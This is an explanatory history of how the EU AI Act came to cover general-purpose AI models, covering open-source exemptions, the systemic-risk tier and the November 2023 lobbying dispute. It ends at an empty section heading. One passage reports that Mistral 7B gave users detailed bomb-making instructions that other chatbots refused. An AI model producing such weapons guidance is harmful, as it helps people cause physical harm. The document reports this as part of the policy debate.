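# Open-source exemptions and the systemic-risk tier in the EU AI Act: the 2023 negotiations and what followed

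## How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act, April 2021 to October 2023

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. Most of the Act deals with particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. One part covers general-purpose AI models, like those behind ChatGPT, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Every company that puts such a model on the EU market has duties under this part. Companies have more duties if their models are in the top tier, which covers models with "systemic risk". Openly released models are partly exempt unless they are in that tier.

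The 2021 proposal contained neither the open-source exemptions nor the systemic-risk tier. Governments, members of the European Parliament and lobbyists developed them over two and a half years of redrafting, and in late 2023 a dispute over them nearly stopped the law from passing.

### How the EU makes a law

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the member states, then amend it "on equal footing", according to the Parliament's briefing *Artificial intelligence act*. Both must approve the law for it to pass.

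The Council and Parliament each settle their own position first. In the Council, a working party of officials goes through the text article by article, the member states' ambassadors approve the result, and ministers adopt it as a "general approach". The country holding the presidency, which changes every six months, chairs this work and drafts the compromises, which is why people in Brussels speak of the Slovenian, French and Czech texts of the AI Act. In Parliament, committees prepare a report under members called rapporteurs, and the full house votes on it. Negotiators for the two institutions then meet behind closed doors in a trilogue, with the Commission as broker. Most of the Council papers from this period are marked restricted, and outsiders followed the talks largely through leaks.

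### Uses, systems and models

The Commission's proposal sorted uses of AI by the harm they could do. *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021), by the law firm Allen & Overy, listed three classes of use, which were unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk. The proposal banned the first class, placed most of its requirements on the second and placed few on the third. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider (the company or person that develops it and places it on the market) had to manage its risks, check its training data and write technical documentation, among other things. A system's class depended on the "intended purpose" that the provider gave it. Software for ranking job applicants, for example, was high-risk because of its purpose, regardless of how it worked.

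This works for a product with a specific purpose, but badly for a text generator that will draft a poem or rank job applicants depending on what the user asks. Such products were already on sale. OpenAI had opened access to its text model in June 2020, inviting users to try it on "virtually any English language task". The quotation comes from *AI Act and Open Source*, a running record of the drafts kept by Open Future, a European think tank that was lobbying for open source.

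The drafters took two years to distinguish clearly between a model and a system. *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 position paper that the open research group EleutherAI signed with Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, LAION and Open Future, gives the plainest account of the difference in the debate. A model takes an input and produces an output. Its developers choose an architecture, and training on data then sets the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine the output for a given input. An AI system is the model together with the software that feeds it inputs and handles its outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-4. One model can be used in many systems, most of them made by companies that had no part in training it.

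A developer who keeps a model's weights private and sells access online can monitor how customers use the model and cut them off. Developers lose this control when they publish the weights, because anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and fine-tune it (train it further for a new task) at a small fraction of the original cost, and nobody can recall the copies. A model with downloadable weights is open-weight whatever its licence. Open source is a narrower term, because an open-source licence traditionally lets people use, study, change and share the software for any purpose. Stability AI published the code and weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022 under a licence that forbids certain uses, so the model is open-weight but not open source in the traditional sense.

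Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that goes into setting the weights. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication. For language models a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The largest version of Llama 2, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2023, has 70 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. That comes to about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the 10^25 at which the Act would eventually draw its line. Compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can estimate it before anyone has tested the model, and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

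### The Council's drafts: out of scope, then in

The first Council draft to address general-purpose AI excluded it. The Slovenian presidency explained why in a progress report of 22 November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). (Nearly all the Council's papers on the file share this title and have to be identified by date.) The presidency reasoned that when another company builds general-purpose technology into its own system, the original provider has little or no influence over whether that system complies with the law. The Council's first compromise text followed a week later. Under its new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system would not trigger any of the Act's requirements. Whoever gave the system a purpose covered by the Act would count as the provider and carry all the duties. The article applied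 to open and closed systems alike.

The Brussels Privacy Hub, in *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, read the Slovenian text as excluding general-purpose systems from the law altogether. The law professor Lilian Edwards, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, criticised the practical result in a passage that Open Future reproduces. She argued that a small company adapting a big model for a high-risk use would have to certify the system, even though it probably could not see the training data and could not compel the model's maker to change anything. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which controlled the data and the models, would have no duties. This is a good objection, and the Slovenian text did not address it. Nor did the draft report that Parliament's rapporteurs, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, published in April 2022, which did not cover general-purpose AI.

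France took over the presidency in January 2022 and reversed the Slovenian approach. Its text of 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), deleted Article 52a and added Articles 4a to 4c. Any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet a selection of the high-risk requirements: risk management, data governance, technical documentation, information for users, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Almost any general-purpose system may be used for something high-risk, so the condition exempted very few. Providers would also have to keep their documentation for ten years and help downstream companies comply.

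Micro, small and medium-sized firms were exempt. So was any provider that ruled out all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. If it later learned of a pattern of misuse, it had to take all necessary measures to stop it. A company that sells access can do that by closing accounts, but it is hard to see what a provider that had already published the weights could do. The French drafters had such providers in mind, because their definition covered general-purpose systems however they reached the market, "including as open source software". Eighteen months later, France opposed binding rules for these same models.

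The Czech presidency, which began in July 2022, kept the French principle but left the details for later. The version that ministers adopted, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), applied the whole chapter of high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses, where France had selected only some. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, therefore describe the Czech text as going a step further. It did so on paper, but the requirements would apply only once the Commission had adopted an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation, to specify and adapt them. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the law's entry into force to do this, and until then developers could not know what the law required.

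The Council presented this as a safeguard, since member states vote on implementing acts and so would "keep the final say". But Bitkom (2022), Germany's digital trade association, thought it improper to take such a central question out of the legislative process and hand it to the EU's administration. BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, objected to the broad regulation of general-purpose AI altogether, arguing that it contradicted the Act's own risk-based approach. In a non-paper (an unofficial position document) that autumn, which Open Future quotes, the US government had argued that suppliers often cannot see how customers use a general-purpose system, so risk duties that depend on the use would be burdensome for them and sometimes impossible to meet.

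The ambassadors agreed the Council's text on 18 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and the ministers adopted the text unchanged on 6 December. The Council therefore entered the 2023 negotiations with a position it had settled before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

### The first fight over open source

By the summer of 2022, the French phrase about open-source software had started a separate argument. In August Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, warned that the EU was about to take the unusual and harmful step of regulating open-source general-purpose AI. Engler argued that open models challenge the dominance of large technology companies and let the public learn how AI works, and that rules on their release would endanger volunteers without making anyone's use of AI safer. Engler preferred to leave an open model unregulated until somebody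 used it for something high-risk. Engler and Andrea Renda then made a fuller proposal at the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels. They wanted the Act to exempt posting a complete model online under an open-source licence but still regulate anyone who deployed it. Free access through an online interface would not qualify, because it does not give the public the model itself.

Ten European software associations also raised open source in a letter published by the Business Software Alliance, but mainly to support their broader demand that the Act exclude general-purpose AI entirely. Open source was the main concern for others, such as the Mozilla Foundation, which accepted rules for general-purpose AI and asked that open releases outside commercial services be exempt only if they came with the information downstream companies needed to comply. Open Future compares all these papers,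 which already contain many of the positions taken later.

Parliament's legal affairs committee wrote the first open-source exemption. Its 2022 opinion would have brought general-purpose systems into the Act with a limited set of duties, but kept open-source AI out until someone put the system into service or made it available "in return for payment". Payment for technical support or for running the system as a service counted. This wording would have exempted a hobbyist or a university, but not a company that gave its model away and lived off support contracts.

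The Council ignored the idea, and its December 2022 definition still covered open-source software. That left Parliament to decide what to do about the carve-out.

### Article 28b

Meanwhile, ChatGPT had changed what members of the European Parliament (MEPs) thought they were regulating. On 14 June 2023 they adopted Parliament's position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to GALA (2023), a network of advertising lawyers. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) introduced the term "foundation model". Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) gives the definition as a model "trained on broad data at scale", designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks.

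A new Article 28b required the provider of any such model, before placing it on the market, to work with independent experts to identify and reduce the risks it could foresee. These included risks to people's health and safety, to their fundamental rights, to democracy and the rule of law, and to the environment. The provider also had to control the quality of its datasets, test the model for performance, safety and cybersecurity, and make the model's use of energy and other resources measurable. It had to run a quality management system, register the model in an EU database, and write technical documentation and keep it for ten years. Providers of generative models had further duties, including guarding against illegal output and publishing a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

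Parliament and the Council now had quite different approaches. The Council's version covered only systems that could end up in a high-risk use. According to the Council's own comparison, Parliament's version covered the models themselves, before anyone had built them into a system, and wrote the requirements into the law instead of leaving them to the Commission. Parliament's version answered Edwards's objection, because it put duties on the people who held the data and the weights. It also had no threshold, so a volunteer project whose model fitted the definition had the same duties as Google.

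The same vote created an open-source exemption in Article 2(5e), but the article's last sentence excluded foundation models from it. According to Muller and Rebrean's *AIA Trilogue Topics*, open-source AI components fell outside the Act unless someone placed them on the market or put them into service as part of a prohibited, high-risk or medium-risk system. The accompanying recitals added that posting components in a public repository does not count as placing them on the market, and that their developers have no duty to help companies that later use them. While the text was still in committee, eight organisations, including Wikimedia, Hugging Face and GitHub, had unsuccessfully asked the rapporteurs to remove the exclusion of foundation models.

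In July, several of them published the longer paper that carries EleutherAI's name, which raises several practical objections to Article 28b. A quality management system presupposes a finished product and staff who know the law, and a volunteer project has neither. Independent auditors cost money. Groups that train models on borrowed supercomputers cannot measure the electricity they use. It is also unclear who keeps the documents for ten years when a project is not a legal entity, and EleutherAI was a loose group of volunteers for nearly three years before it became one. By the paper's count, several hundred open models already fitted Parliament's definition.

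The signatories also argued that openness lets outsiders find some of the problems a regulator would otherwise have to look for. Their best example is the Lensa app, which turned women's selfies into sexualised pictures. Lensa ran on Stable Diffusion, whose training data was open to search, so a reporter could find the kind of images behind the behaviour. That would have been impossible with a closed model. The argument is sound for harms that outsiders can detect, such as bias or leaked personal data, but weaker for deliberate misuse by someone who downloads a capable model. The signatories also had a stake in the outcome, because they would have had to comply with the rules.

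Those who wanted the Act to cover open models worried about misuse, among other things. Muller and Rebrean, of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, quoted the Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, acknowledging that giving everyone freedom means "giving evil people freedom, too". They also objected that nobody had yet defined open-source AI (the Open Source Initiative had only started trying in June 2023), and that an exemption without a definition would encourage companies to claim it falsely. They doubted that the exemption would help open developers commercially, because a company building a high-risk product would avoid components that had never met the Act's standards. They did not rule out some relief, but they wanted a strict definition, a check of each duty to see whether open developers could meet it, and a power to intervene when a risk became too great.

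In the spring of 2023, the AI Now Institute, a US research group, had published a brief signed by many researchers. The institute insisted on duties at the development stage for all general-purpose AI and did not treat open source separately. Law and Krier (2023), in *Open-source provisions for large models in the AI Act*, looked for compromises between the camps. Both worked at Google DeepMind, which had a commercial interest in which models the rules covered.

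Much of this disagreement arose because people had different developers in mind. When the Future of Life Institute and nine other groups called for duties on developers in late 2022, they wrote that only "a handful" of providers existed, all of them very well resourced. EleutherAI counted several hundred models, many from universities and volunteers. Both were right, because a handful of companies were training the most powerful models, but a definition without a threshold also covered all the other developers.

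### Catastrophic risk reaches Brussels

The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, including human extinction, was lobbying on the AI Act well before ChatGPT. In its 2022 papers, as quoted by Open Future, the institute made arguments more typical of consumer protection than of extreme risk. It argued that general-purpose software spreads into new areas faster than the EU can pass laws, that developers abroad should share responsibility with the European companies that use their products, and that a flaw in one model recurs in the several hundred applications that companies build on it. The digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now signed on to these arguments.

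Open discussion of catastrophic risk from AI came in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April a dozen MEPs working on the Act, including both rapporteurs, replied with a letter that promised rules tailored to foundation models and called for a world summit on AI. In May hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement, drafted by the Center for AI Safety, that called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the Commission, quoted the statement to the European Parliament in her State of the Union speech on 13 September and proposed an international panel on AI similar to the one on climate change.

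Article 28b, which Parliament adopted three months after the pause letter, lists risks that owe more to product safety and fundamental rights than to the letter. The Council's negotiating papers took up the letter's concerns only in October, and in milder words. A Council of the EU note, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 17 October, called for heightened attention to models with capabilities "not yet fully understood", in view of possible "systemic risk". It gave two examples: risk to life or public health at large, and damage to democracy through massive disinformation. A pandemic started with a model's help would fit the first. The note does not mention extinction, but it does call for safeguards against systems producing harmful output through "autonomous use" as well as through misuse by people.

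### Two tiers

The trilogue opened on 14 June, within hours of Parliament's vote, and negotiators spent the first months on easier issues. Foundation models came up at the third political meeting, on 2 and 3 October in Strasbourg. The Commission verbally suggested "a two-tier compromise solution" there, according to the French news service Contexte, whose report Open Future learned of through a newsletter. Developers of all foundation models would follow basic good practice on documentation and testing, and models with significant impact would also be subject to measures such as outside audits. Nobody had yet decided where to draw the line between the two tiers, and one source told Contexte only that "size could be a criterion".

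Open Future noticed at once that the tiered approach resembled the July paper. In that paper, the open-source groups had proposed baseline duties for all foundation models (risk assessment, data governance, documentation and the special duties for generative models). The rest of Article 28b would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or that crossed a threshold set by a new AI Office. The resemblance does not show that the Commission borrowed the idea, because a tier is the obvious compromise between a Parliament that wanted rules for every model and a Council that had none for models as such.

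Two weeks later the Spanish presidency added detail to the idea in a note of 17 October. It called the options "landing zones" and offered no legal wording, but much of what the Act now contains is recognisable in the note. Every provider of a foundation model would document the model and its training, evaluate it by standard methods, give information to downstream companies and let those companies test the model. Providers of "very capable" models would also have to submit to regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by outside testers vetted by the AI Office, set up a system for assessing and mitigating risks, including systemic ones, and accept compliance checks by independent auditors. They would also draw up a voluntary code of conduct together because, as the Council of the EU acknowledged, knowledge of systemic risks and of the tools against them was still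 evolving.

"Very capable" was difficult to define. The note described such models as going beyond the current state of the art, which taken literally excluded every existing model, and this was roughly the intention. The threshold was to match the training compute of the best models expected in 2024 and 2025, so that the tier would cover the leading models when the law took effect. A model that reached the threshold would be presumed very capable, and its provider would have to notify the AI Office. The provider could rebut the presumption by showing that the model was less capable than its compute suggested. The Office could also, in exceptional cases, put a model below the threshold into the tier, notably after a warning from scientists.

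The drafters had limited trust in the compute measure, noting that it rested on very recent research into language models alone and would need updating as training became more efficient. They suggested also considering the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model. They proposed a separate set of duties for general-purpose systems in wide use, with provisional thresholds of 10,000 business users or 45 million end users, reasoning that even a mediocre model could be dangerous if enough people used it.

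The note contained little on open source. It gave the AI Office a forum for working with open-source developers on best practice, but had no exemption for open foundation models at either level. The open-source groups had got the tiers they asked for and nothing else. Commercial lobbyists were also dissatisfied. The next day the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE published *AI Act trilogues* (2023), which asked that any requirements on these models focus on sharing information and supporting compliance along the supply chain, and called open-source exemptions "essential for innovation".

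When the negotiators met again on 24 October, they seemed to agree. Kohn and van Neerven report that a tiered approach now looked likely and that Parliament had given up its plan for uniform rules for all foundation models. The stricter duties would fall on the most powerful models, and so mainly on companies from outside Europe, which should have made them easy for European governments to accept. But on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy turned against the tiered approach in the Council's telecommunications working party.

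## November 2023: three governments reject rules for foundation models

### The presidency's draft

On 5 November, four days before that meeting, the Spanish presidency had turned its October note into legal wording. According to *AI Act at risk* (2023), the law firm Taylor Wessing's account of the month, every provider of a foundation model would have to document the model's performance and limits and show that it had complied with copyright law. Providers of the most powerful models would also have to register them in an EU database, assess their systemic risks and undergo audits. Companies that licensed a general-purpose system to customers for high-risk uses would have to name the possible high-risk uses and give those customers the information they needed to comply.

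Two days later the presidency added an enforcement plan, which Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) describes. The Commission alone would investigate and enforce certain duties on foundation models, either after a complaint or on its own initiative, and could demand access to a model. The Commission would have to use adversarial testing for the top models, which the presidency now called "high-impact".

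The negotiators still disagreed about who should decide which models counted as high-impact. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria in secondary legislation within 18 months of the Act entering into force. Parliament thought the decision too important to delegate and wanted the criteria in the Act itself. On 8 November its rapporteurs, Tudorache and Benifei, sent a first set of criteria to the other MEPs working on the file, for discussion the next day. Nobody in these exchanges questioned whether the most powerful models should have rules.

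### The breakdown

At the working party meeting on 9 November, officials from several governments spoke against any regulation of foundation models. Euractiv (2023) reported that France had led the opposition and won over Germany and Italy. On 10 November, Parliament's negotiators left a technical meeting with their Council counterparts two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss.

France, Germany and Italy could not have blocked the law alone, because the Council approves laws by qualified majority and a blocking minority needs at least four states. But together they have nearly half of the EU's population, and Spain was very unlikely to try to outvote them on a law they had supported until then.

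Kai Zenner, the digital policy adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who walked out. The following Wednesday he told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that he would have put the Act's chances at "maybe 0% or 10%" the previous Friday, but now thought they were even. The presidency had started mediating directly with the governments concerned, and everyone knew that the last trilogue of the year was on 6 December and that Europeans would elect a new Parliament in June.

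Tudorache called foundation models the most difficult of three open issues. The others were police use of remote biometric identification and the division of enforcement between Brussels and the member states. He thought the negotiators would have to settle all three in parallel, so they could trade a concession on one for a gain on another.

Parliament insisted that the Act itself contain the rules for foundation models. On 15 November, in remarks quoted in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, Benifei said the negotiators could instead leave the rules to a future AI body and implementing acts, but added that delegating was "not the desired scenario". The Council had done much the same with general-purpose systems in 2022.

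Two days later, French president Emmanuel Macron said the law should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to the AFP report *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (Manila Bulletin, 2023). He was speaking by video message to a start-up event in Paris for the launch of Kyutai, a Paris research laboratory with almost €300 million in funding that planned to develop AI models and share its research openly.

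### The non-paper

On Saturday 18 November, Italy, France and Germany circulated a joint position, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. They argued that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and that the risks lie in how people apply AI systems. The law could therefore cover general-purpose systems, but the governments opposed "un-tested norms" for the models underneath. Under this approach, Meyer (2023) explained in the *Fortune* article *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

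The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models. The mandatory element was a model card, a document in which a developer describes how a model works, what it can do and what its limits are. The governments' examples of its contents were the number of parameters (another word for weights), the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. They noted that developers already published such information. They said only that a governance body "could" write guidelines and "could" check how developers applied the cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority would make suspected violations public.

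The governments proposed no sanctions at first. They would consider them only after an observation period of unspecified length, and only if developers had repeatedly broken the code's transparency requirements and failed to correct breaches that others reported. A sanction system "could" then follow, after an impact assessment. Breaches of the code's security provisions would not count. If a developer published a model card stating that its own testers had got the model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it would meet the one mandatory requirement, and no authority could make it act on the finding.

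The governments wrote only one sentence about the tiers, that they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models". They gave no separate reason for this.

Three days later the Future of Life Institute published *Miles Apart* (2023), a comparison of the proposals then in circulation. It ranked the non-paper last for the number of provisions on foundation models and general-purpose systems, below the executive order that President Biden had signed on 30 October. The non-paper was also weaker than the position that the Council, including these three governments, had adopted in December 2022. The institute was campaigning against the non-paper, but the comparison with 2022 is easy to confirm, because the Council's text at least provided for binding requirements and had no grace period from sanctions of the kind the three governments now wanted.

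An anonymous Parliament official told Euractiv that the non-paper was "a declaration of war". Voss, a Christian Democrat who was not hostile to German industry, said that Parliament could not accept it. Meyer quotes him as arguing that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act". Carme Artigas, Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI, was open to changing the rules for foundation models as long as the transparency requirements survived, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act negotiations around foundational models continue* (2023). The Commission had already offered a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers and softened the duties.

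### Mistral's case

Arthur Mensch and two other researchers, who had worked at DeepMind and Meta, founded Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023. They raised €105 million within weeks and released their first model, Mistral 7B, that autumn. Users could get it to give detailed bomb-making instructions, which Llama, ChatGPT and Bard refused to provide. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said in an onstage interview in October, according to Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023). He thought it best to build a model that can answer anything and then instruct it on what it may answer. He called Mistral's models "almost" a programming language. In his view, the maker of an application was responsible for distributing it safely, and a company like Mistral should supply the tools to do so.

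Mensch developed the comparison in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. He argued that a foundation model is an engine without a specific use. People can write malware in the programming language C, he said, but governments respond by banning malware and strengthening networks rather than by regulating C. He described language models as a way of programming computers at a higher level of abstraction than C, and argued that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

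This argument is partly right, and it matches the Act's original approach, which classified products by purpose, something a model does not have. But a programmer who writes malware in C must already know how to write it, whereas Mistral 7B could supply the bomb instructions itself. The help a model offers someone with bad intentions depends on the data its developer trained it on and whether the developer taught it to refuse. The developer settles both before any application exists.

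Cédric O, Mistral's adviser on public affairs, was also one of its co-founders and shareholders, and had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. He made another comparison in May 2026, when he told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that nobody regulates hammers, but the law forbids hitting people with them (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O*, 2026). The inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, replied that a hammer does not decide where it strikes.

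O's more substantial objection was to using training compute as a trigger, because a compute threshold treats a model that helps the weather service study clouds the same as one that recommends cat videos. He would have accepted "very strong" duties for AI in risky fields, or for companies with so many users that society depends on them. The Spanish presidency's October note had already included a category based on user numbers. O also wrongly told the inquiry that developers above the threshold have to ask for authorisation. They have to notify the Commission.

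He denied being against regulation. He said that the Act had very good things in it, that its original version had been balanced, and that some of its rules should be stricter, including those for AI products aimed at children, which he now sells. He said that in 2023 Mistral had made known its "scepticism" about regulating the technology itself. That position is compatible with wanting an AI Act, but also with wanting the part on foundation models taken out, as the company's critics accused it of wanting.

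### Aleph Alpha's two positions

Aleph Alpha, a developer of language models in Heidelberg, joined two other companies and an association of AI firms in signing a more detailed proposal on 24 October, the day of the fourth trilogue. In this statement, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), they were "not opposed" to tiers but rejected compute as the measure. They argued that it has no bearing on a model's risk, would need constant updating and would be easy to get around. They were right about the updating, as the Spanish drafters had already said. But they went too far in claiming that compute has no bearing on risk, since models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. They also mistakenly defined the unit of compute as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, not how much arithmetic went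 into a model.

They wanted to divide models by openness instead. All developers would have to document their models and do internal red-teaming. A developer that also published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Developers of closed models would also need outside red-teaming before release, a system for managing risks (including systemic ones) and independent audits after release. This open-source exemption was generous because it covered models of any power. Publication was also "subject to" intellectual property and business secrets, so companies could have withheld some material and still counted as open.

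Even so, these were binding duties on models, and much stricter for closed models than anything in the non-paper that the German government signed 25 days later. In lobbying papers that the German group LobbyControl obtained, however, Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only applications, not models. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which reports the papers, gives no date for them, so it is hard to tell whether the company changed its mind or was asking Brussels and Berlin for different things.

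### What is known about the lobbying

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks business influence in Brussels, wanted strict rules for AI. Its account draws on work by LobbyControl and a French counterpart, the Observatoire des multinationales. Much of the account describes meetings and appointments that others can check.

Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha met German ministers and state secretaries twelve times, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz and the economy minister, Robert Habeck. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, met the whole government as a guest at the cabinet's retreat in August. Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department a little over two months after the company was founded, when it had 22 employees. Mistral also attended a dinner with Macron at the Élysée. Mensch and O sat on the French prime minister's advisory committee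 on generative AI, along with representatives of Google and Meta.

O's position drew the most criticism. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* says that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer, put him in charge of EU relations, and relied on him to push the French government against rules for foundation models. He and two others also started an open letter, signed by 150 European companies, that said the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying his former colleagues in government, but it reports no ruling that he broke the ban. PYMNTS reported that Catherine Morin-Desailly, a centrist senator, accused O and Mistral in the Senate of trying to weaken the law.

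The group also found that O, while a minister in 2022, had said at a conference in New York, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." In 2026 he testified that his positions had not changed "one iota". He may have been referring to other rules in New York, since he negotiated the EU's laws on digital platforms and still defends them.

It is harder to show what this access achieved. The most direct evidence is a post by Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French AI company, Dust, who was also at the Élysée dinner. He marvelled that he had said something one week and heard the head of state announce a policy based on it the next, but the post does not mention the AI Act. In Germany, the government's position matched Aleph Alpha's lobbying papers, but it also matched what BusinessEurope had been saying since 2022 and the Commission's own 2021 design. Ministers could have taken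 the idea that the law should regulate uses from any of these sources, and the start-ups gave them a national reason to act on it.

In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million. The two had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying on the Act, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had been a front for Microsoft. Luca Bertuzzi, the journalist who broke much of the November news, had heard from people involved in the file that the big American companies lobbied less towards the end because Mistral was doing it for them. American companies stood to gain from what Mistral wanted, but Mistral had its own reasons for lobbying, and the overlap in dates does not establish that it acted on Microsoft's behalf.

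### The case for rules on the model

Mistral's opponents also addressed how work should be divided between the company that trains a model and the company that builds on it. In *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023), the Future of Life Institute accepted that application makers have to deal with the risks of their particular use, but argued that they cannot repair the model. A careful developer can catch some of a model's factual errors, it argued, but would have far fewer to catch if the model were more accurate. Bias in the training data also affects every product built on the model. The institute had argued since 2022 that a single flaw in a model turns up in every product that uses it.

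Lilian Edwards had objected to the Slovenian text two years earlier on similar grounds, arguing that a small firm that builds, for example, a recruitment tool on someone else's model has to answer for data that another company holds. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms, opposed the non-paper because it brought this problem back. In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Jascha Bareis made the same point about public agencies, which would also carry costs and liability that belonged to the developers.

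Mistral had a partial answer to this argument, because a small firm can retrain an open-weight model itself, whereas it has to use a closed model as the provider supplies it. The argument is therefore weaker against Mistral than against OpenAI, but it still partly applies, because retraining takes skill and money and does not reveal what was in the original data. The three governments proposed to address the problem with model cards, which would tell the firm about a flaw without obliging anyone to fix it.

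The institute also doubted that codes of conduct and model cards would do much. Twitter had withdrawn from the EU's voluntary code on disinformation, and the Commission could do nothing about it. Google researchers had introduced model cards in 2019, and much of the industry already used them, so requiring them would change little. Developers also write the cards themselves, with no outside check.

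At the end of the month, a group of researchers, think tanks and civil-society organisations published a letter backing the Spanish presidency's approach. According to *Prominent Scholars and Organizations Back Spanish Approach for Managing AI Risks* (2023), they wanted the developers of foundation models to carry responsibility, partly to protect small companies downstream, and urged lawmakers to resist lobbying by large technology companies. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group that signed the letter, quotes its political argument in *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach*. The letter argued that other governments had produced codes, institutes and an executive order, but Europe could be the first to pass a general AI law that covered foundation models. In a separate letter that reached the German government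 on 28 November, AI experts warned that dropping foundation models would leave a weakened or failed Act that people would regard as "a historic failure".

Industry associations had published their own appeal five days earlier. In DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), the heads of more than thirty associations supported the governments' move to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. They argued that nobody can measure whether a model is "high-impact", a reasonable worry when the negotiators had not yet agreed how to do so. They also warned that a company with 50 employees could spend well over €300,000 to bring one AI product to market under the Act. But the downstream firm selling the product pays that cost, and relieving the model's developer of duties does not reduce it. The cost may well go up if the developer hands over less information.

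### Extinction and industrial policy

The Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter in March, and its president, Max Tegmark, regards AI as a threat to human survival. On 26 November he argued with O on X. In the part Meyer quotes, Tegmark objected to the conflict of interest when former ministers do political work on subjects they were once in charge of.

The institute's campaign relied mostly on arguments of this kind. On its page about the non-paper, the institute did warn of catastrophic misuse, saying that few other products can give people instructions for building weapons or spreading pathogens, and it compared the hammer argument with the slogan that guns don't kill people, but it did not mention extinction. In Future of Life Institute's *Save the EU AI Act* (2023), a newsletter from the end of the month, the passage addressed to European lawmakers covered the burden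 on small businesses, the profits of American companies and a poll in which over 80% of Europeans sided with the institute. Further down, the newsletter discussed nuclear escalation and AI that might help someone make a bioweapon. The institute evidently thought that governments worried about competitiveness would be more receptive to arguments about small firms.

In his testimony, O traced the rules to "Elon Musk's letter" on the systemic risks of AI, the pause letter that Musk had signed. He said the Commission "woke up" after it and decided that it urgently had to regulate large models. He is right that the vocabulary of systemic risk and the special tier for powerful models appeared in the autumn of 2023, after the letter. But Parliament's Article 28b grew out of product safety and fundamental rights, and France had brought general-purpose systems into the draft in May 2022, the month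 O left the government.

The governments hardly discussed catastrophic risks, though they did not argue that these were imaginary. In the non-paper they wrote of a "global race of AI" in which European companies needed room to emerge. French, German and Italian ministers had met technology companies in October to discuss industrial cooperation on AI, and Habeck afterwards asked for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI". In April, an internal memo in his ministry had recommended that it become "visible" in the field because of all the press coverage.

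### Why European companies fought a tier meant for American ones

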